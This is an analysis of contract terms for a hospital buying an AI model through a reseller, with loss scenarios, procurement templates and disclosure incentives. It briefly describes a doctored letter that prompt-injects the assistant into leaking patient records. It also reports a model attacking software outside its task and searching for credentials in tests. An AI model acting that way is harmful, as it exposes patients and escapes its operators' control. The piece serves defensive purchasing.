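The hospital puts the Gray Swan result, the test of the confirmation policy and the coverage of the monitoring in a schedule, a list at the back of the contract. Its lawyers would need to adapt the following terms to state law, but the terms can be this short:

1. We attach dated copies of the system card and the developer's safety framework. They are a record of what the Hospital read. Only the statements in the Schedule are warranties.
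2. The Supplier warrants that each statement in the Schedule is true on the day of signing, and that the Schedule lists every known difference between the version tested and the version the Hospital will use.
3. For the whole term, the Supplier will keep three safeguards running: staff approval before the assistant sends anything, OpenAI's monitoring, and alerts to the Hospital's security team.
4. The Supplier will give 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, its instructions, its data sources, the interface or a safeguard. Within 7 days of learning of it, the Supplier will report any error in the Schedule and any change to the developer's framework.
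5. The Hospital may test the assistant with simulated attacks before signing and after every change. Once a year, the Supplier will deliver an independent auditor's report on whether the safeguards ran.
6. These terms prevail over all online terms. The Hospital will also follow the developer's acceptable use policy.
7. The Supplier will seek matching promises from the developer. It answers for the developer's failures as if they were its own.
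8. If the Hospital reasonably suspects a breach, it may suspend the assistant and pay nothing while it is off. It may leave if a statement in the Schedule was false, if the Supplier fails to restore a safeguard within 10 days, or within 90 days of hearing that the developer has weakened its framework. The Supplier will refund the fees for the unused period.
9. The Supplier will pay up to $6 million for losses from a breach of these terms, including the cost of notifying patients, answering regulators and settling claims. The limit is $2 million for an error in the Schedule that it reported on time. Refunds are extra.
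10. If a safeguard was off when a leak happened, the Supplier must show that the leak would have happened anyway.

Attaching dated copies is useful because published figures can change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post. Astra's hallucination rate was listed as 4.2% in the early afternoon of 3 September, 2% by that evening, and 4.2% again by the evening of 4 September. OpenAI said that most test results vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card offers "barely any details" on this test, not even the number of questions.

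The wording of commitments changes too. In February 2026, Anthropic edited the card for Claude Opus 4.6, narrowing a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that it was restoring the wording of an earlier card, which is a good reason for the edit. But a customer who had read the first version and kept no copy would find it hard to prove its wording.

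The notice periods resemble those in GSA's clause for federal agencies. The list of changes follows advice from TAIRC, which points out that a new instruction, filter, data source or subcontractor can make old tests unreliable even if the product keeps its name. Models also change quickly. By November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed an addendum to the Astra card for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and an October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the reseller moved the hospital to one of these cheaper models, the attached card would mostly describe a different model.

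The reseller will probably resist the seventh term most. Suppose it passes $700,000 of the hospital's $2 million on to OpenAI. OpenAI's standard terms would then cap the reseller's claim against OpenAI at about $700,000, while the reseller could owe the hospital $6 million. National Law Review nevertheless recommends making the vendor responsible for everything its subcontractors do, because the customer often can't inspect them itself. The hospital should also check that the reseller has enough insurance to cover the $6 million, since the reseller could otherwise go bankrupt before paying.

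### Three events

The reseller's ordinary terms have the same disclaimer, exclusions and one-year cap as OpenAI's, and give no refund to a customer who leaves early.

In the first event, the hospital discovers after three months that a result in the Schedule was false when the hospital signed. The test had used a version with an extra filter that the hospital's assistant lacks. After some odd replies, the hospital has already spent $300,000 checking letters by hand. Under the added terms, it ends the contract, gets back $1.5 million for the nine unused months and recovers the $300,000. Under the ordinary terms, it would probably get nothing. A court can sometimes undo a contract because of an innocent but important misstatement. However, the hospital would have to show that it relied on the result, and the reseller would point to its entire-agreement clause.

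In the second, the reseller decides after six months that routine replies no longer need staff approval, and doesn't tell the hospital. Two months later a doctored letter gets the assistant to send patients' records to a stranger, which costs the hospital $5 million. The hospital leaves a month later. Under the added terms it recovers the $5 million and gets a $500,000 refund for the last three months of the year. Under the ordinary terms most of the loss is consequential, so the hospital might get nothing. American privacy law requires a company that handles patient records for a hospital to sign an agreement protecting them, and a claim under that agreement might succeed, but the ordinary cap would probably limit the recovery to $2 million.

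The tenth term would matter more if the reseller had kept staff approval but lost the monitoring, for instance by moving to an interface that OpenAI doesn't monitor. The monitoring runs alongside the assistant's work, and OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitoring stops it. The hospital would therefore struggle to prove that monitoring would have prevented the leak. With the tenth term, the reseller would have to prove that the leak would have happened even with monitoring.

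In the third case, OpenAI rewrites its framework after eight months and drops a commitment the hospital liked, but the assistant and its safeguards stay the same. The hospital has lost nothing, so it can't claim damages. Under the ordinary terms, it must stay for the remaining two years and pay another $4 million. The added terms let it leave a month later with a $500,000 refund. If installing and testing a replacement would cost $600,000, most hospitals would stay. The right to leave is still useful because it gives the reseller a reason to answer the hospital's questions about the new framework.

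| Event | Loss | Recovery under ordinary terms | Recovery under added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported result was false at signing | $300,000 | Probably nothing | $1.8 million, including a $1.5 million refund |
| The reseller weakens a safeguard after six months | $5 million | Nothing to $2 million | $5.5 million, including a $500,000 refund |
| OpenAI rewrites its framework; the safeguards stay | None | Nothing | A $500,000 refund if the hospital leaves |

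The reseller would want to be paid for taking on this risk. If it thinks there is a 2% chance each year of paying out $5 million, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, or 5% of the price. That seems a fair amount for the hospital to pay. The reseller decides whether the approval step stays on, so it can prevent the loss more cheaply than the hospital can.

### Published templates and advice to US states

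The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, invites other agencies to copy and edit its vendor agreement, incident response plan and AI FactSheet, a form in which a vendor describes its product. A completed FactSheet is a better source of statements for the Schedule than a system card, because the vendor gives it to the buyer and it describes the product on sale. A hospital that buys through a reseller should ask for both documents, because the reseller may know little about how OpenAI tested the model.

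IEEE 3119, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2025), guides a purchasing team through defining the problem, writing the tender, evaluating vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. It is 177 pages long and costs about $172. It helps a hospital decide which risks need a contract term but does not supply the wording. A team could use it to choose the statements for the Schedule and use the GovAI agreement to draft the terms around them. The EU's model clauses do supply wording, but they leave liability to the main contract (European Commission, 2023), so a buyer who used only those clauses would have no counterpart to the ninth term.

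Most state contracts contain little of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while 5.3% dealt with transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These shares are based on the number of provisions, so they don't show how strong the provisions are.

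The same memo advises states to adopt standard AI clauses, to review riskier purchases more closely, and to require a fact sheet before they award or renew any AI contract. Focusing review on riskier purchases would save the most effort, because a hospital doesn't need ten extra terms to buy a tool that summarises public reports. The fact sheet would help at renewal, when a vendor may have changed the model several times since the original purchase. But a fact sheet only discloses information, so the state also needs terms like the second and eighth above to let it leave the contract if the fact sheet is wrong.

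The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* recommends short, clear contracts and warns that unrealistic demands about transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or end them. The draft therefore contains no promise that the assistant will resist a given share of attacks. If the hospital insisted on one, the reseller would probably refuse or choose a meaninglessly low rate.

### Small buyers and joint purchasing

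A clinic that pays $50,000 a year can't expect all ten terms. It can probably get the first term, as well as notice of changes, the right to test and perhaps the right to leave with a refund, because these cost an honest reseller little. It might also get a warranty limited to what the reseller itself knows. A higher cap, a yearly audit report and responsibility for OpenAI's failures are unlikely, because one bad claim could cost the reseller more than the clinic pays in decades.

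The clinic can make up for some of this by taking on less risk. TAIRC suggests that smaller agencies narrow the use, run a controlled pilot or have the vendor support their testing. If the clinic's assistant can draft replies but cannot send them, a doctored letter can do much less damage, and the missing cap matters less.

Many school districts also lack the capacity to check vendors' claims or negotiate protective contracts, according to J.B. Branch's *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), which proposes that states give them technical help. A state could test a product once and share the results with every district, which would save more than sending each district a contract template it has no staff to negotiate.

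Joint purchasing gives small buyers the bargaining power of a large one. Forty clinics each paying $50,000 a year are together worth $2 million a year to a reseller, as much as the hospital group. If negotiating the ten terms costs $40,000 in legal fees, each clinic pays $1,000 instead of spending most of a year's subscription to negotiate alone. American states already buy this way. The Federation of American Scientists found that more than four in five state AI contracts in one dataset went through NASPO ValuePoint, a programme in which one state negotiates a contract that others can join. The GovAI Coalition runs an online collection of AI contracts, which members can use as models or, where the contract allows, buy from directly.

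The drawback is that every buyer gets the same mistakes. The first contract often becomes the template for the later ones, and some state AI contracts last ten years or more. If the lead state forgets to ask for notice of changes, dozens of agencies may go without it.

A liability cap can also protect each buyer less when several buyers share it. If one weakened safeguard exposes patients at all 40 clinics and the $6 million limit applies to the whole contract, an equal split gives each clinic at most $150,000. The lead buyer should make the limit apply to each clinic separately, or at least set a higher total. The reseller has good reason to resist, as would an insurer, because one fault in a shared product can hurt every customer at once. The clinics may therefore have to accept a total between $6 million and the $240 million that separate limits would allow.

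### Whether strict terms would lead developers to publish less

If customers can bring claims over statements in a system card, the developer has most reason to remove the precise favourable ones, such as a low attack rate or a promise that monitoring covers every use of a tool, because they are the easiest to prove false. They are also the most useful to buyers. A lawyer would prefer a vague statement such as "Astra is highly resistant to prompt injection", which gives the hospital almost no information.

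Contract claims give developers less reason to remove bad news. OpenAI reports that Astra received more flags than its predecessor for searching for credentials, such as passwords, in a simulation of internal coding work. It also reports that, in simulated security tests run by a British government institute, Astra attacked open-source software outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet. A buyer who has read these results would struggle to claim it was misled about them, so publishing them protects OpenAI from such claims. Strict contract terms might therefore produce longer cards with more warnings and fewer useful numbers.

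The draft reduces this risk by warranting three statements and treating the rest of the card as background. The lower limit in the ninth term also gives a reseller more reason to report errors promptly. This incentive is imperfect because a report still lets the hospital leave with a refund, but a reseller that hides an error risks $4 million more if records leak.

Developers may also move the details out of public view. TAIRC recommends confidential annexes, which let a vendor show a customer sensitive evidence without publishing it. These make sense for filter details that attackers could exploit. But if large customers get the real test results privately, a developer loses much of its commercial reason to publish them, and small clinics and outside researchers will know less than they do now. A large buyer can limit the damage by accepting confidential annexes only for facts that would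 help an attacker or reveal a genuine trade secret, and by requiring the rest to appear in the public card.
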